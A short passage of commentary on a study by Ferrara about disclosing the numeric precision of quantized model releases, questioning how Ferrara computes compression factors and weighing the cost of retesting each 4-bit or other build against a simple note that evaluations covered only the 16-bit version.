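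Ferrara calls naming the precision "a small, cheap, and specific ask", which seems right, since a team with a record like the coding company's already has the information. The figure should be measured bits per weight. Ferrara writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but those factors look like the ratio of 16 bits to the measured sizes (16 ÷ 4.9 and 16 ÷ 1.13). In Ferrara's own measurements, the labels mostly overstated compression.

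Retesting each build takes more work. Ferrara's protocol collects five answers to each of 480 prompts, so one build produces 2,400 answers and, with two judges, 4,800 labels. A developer that releases eight precisions would need 19,200 answers, as well as people to check the labels in every language. The developer also can't test files that other people make from its weights. Where retesting isn't possible, a note that the evaluation covered only the 16-bit version would still help someone about to download a 4-bit one.
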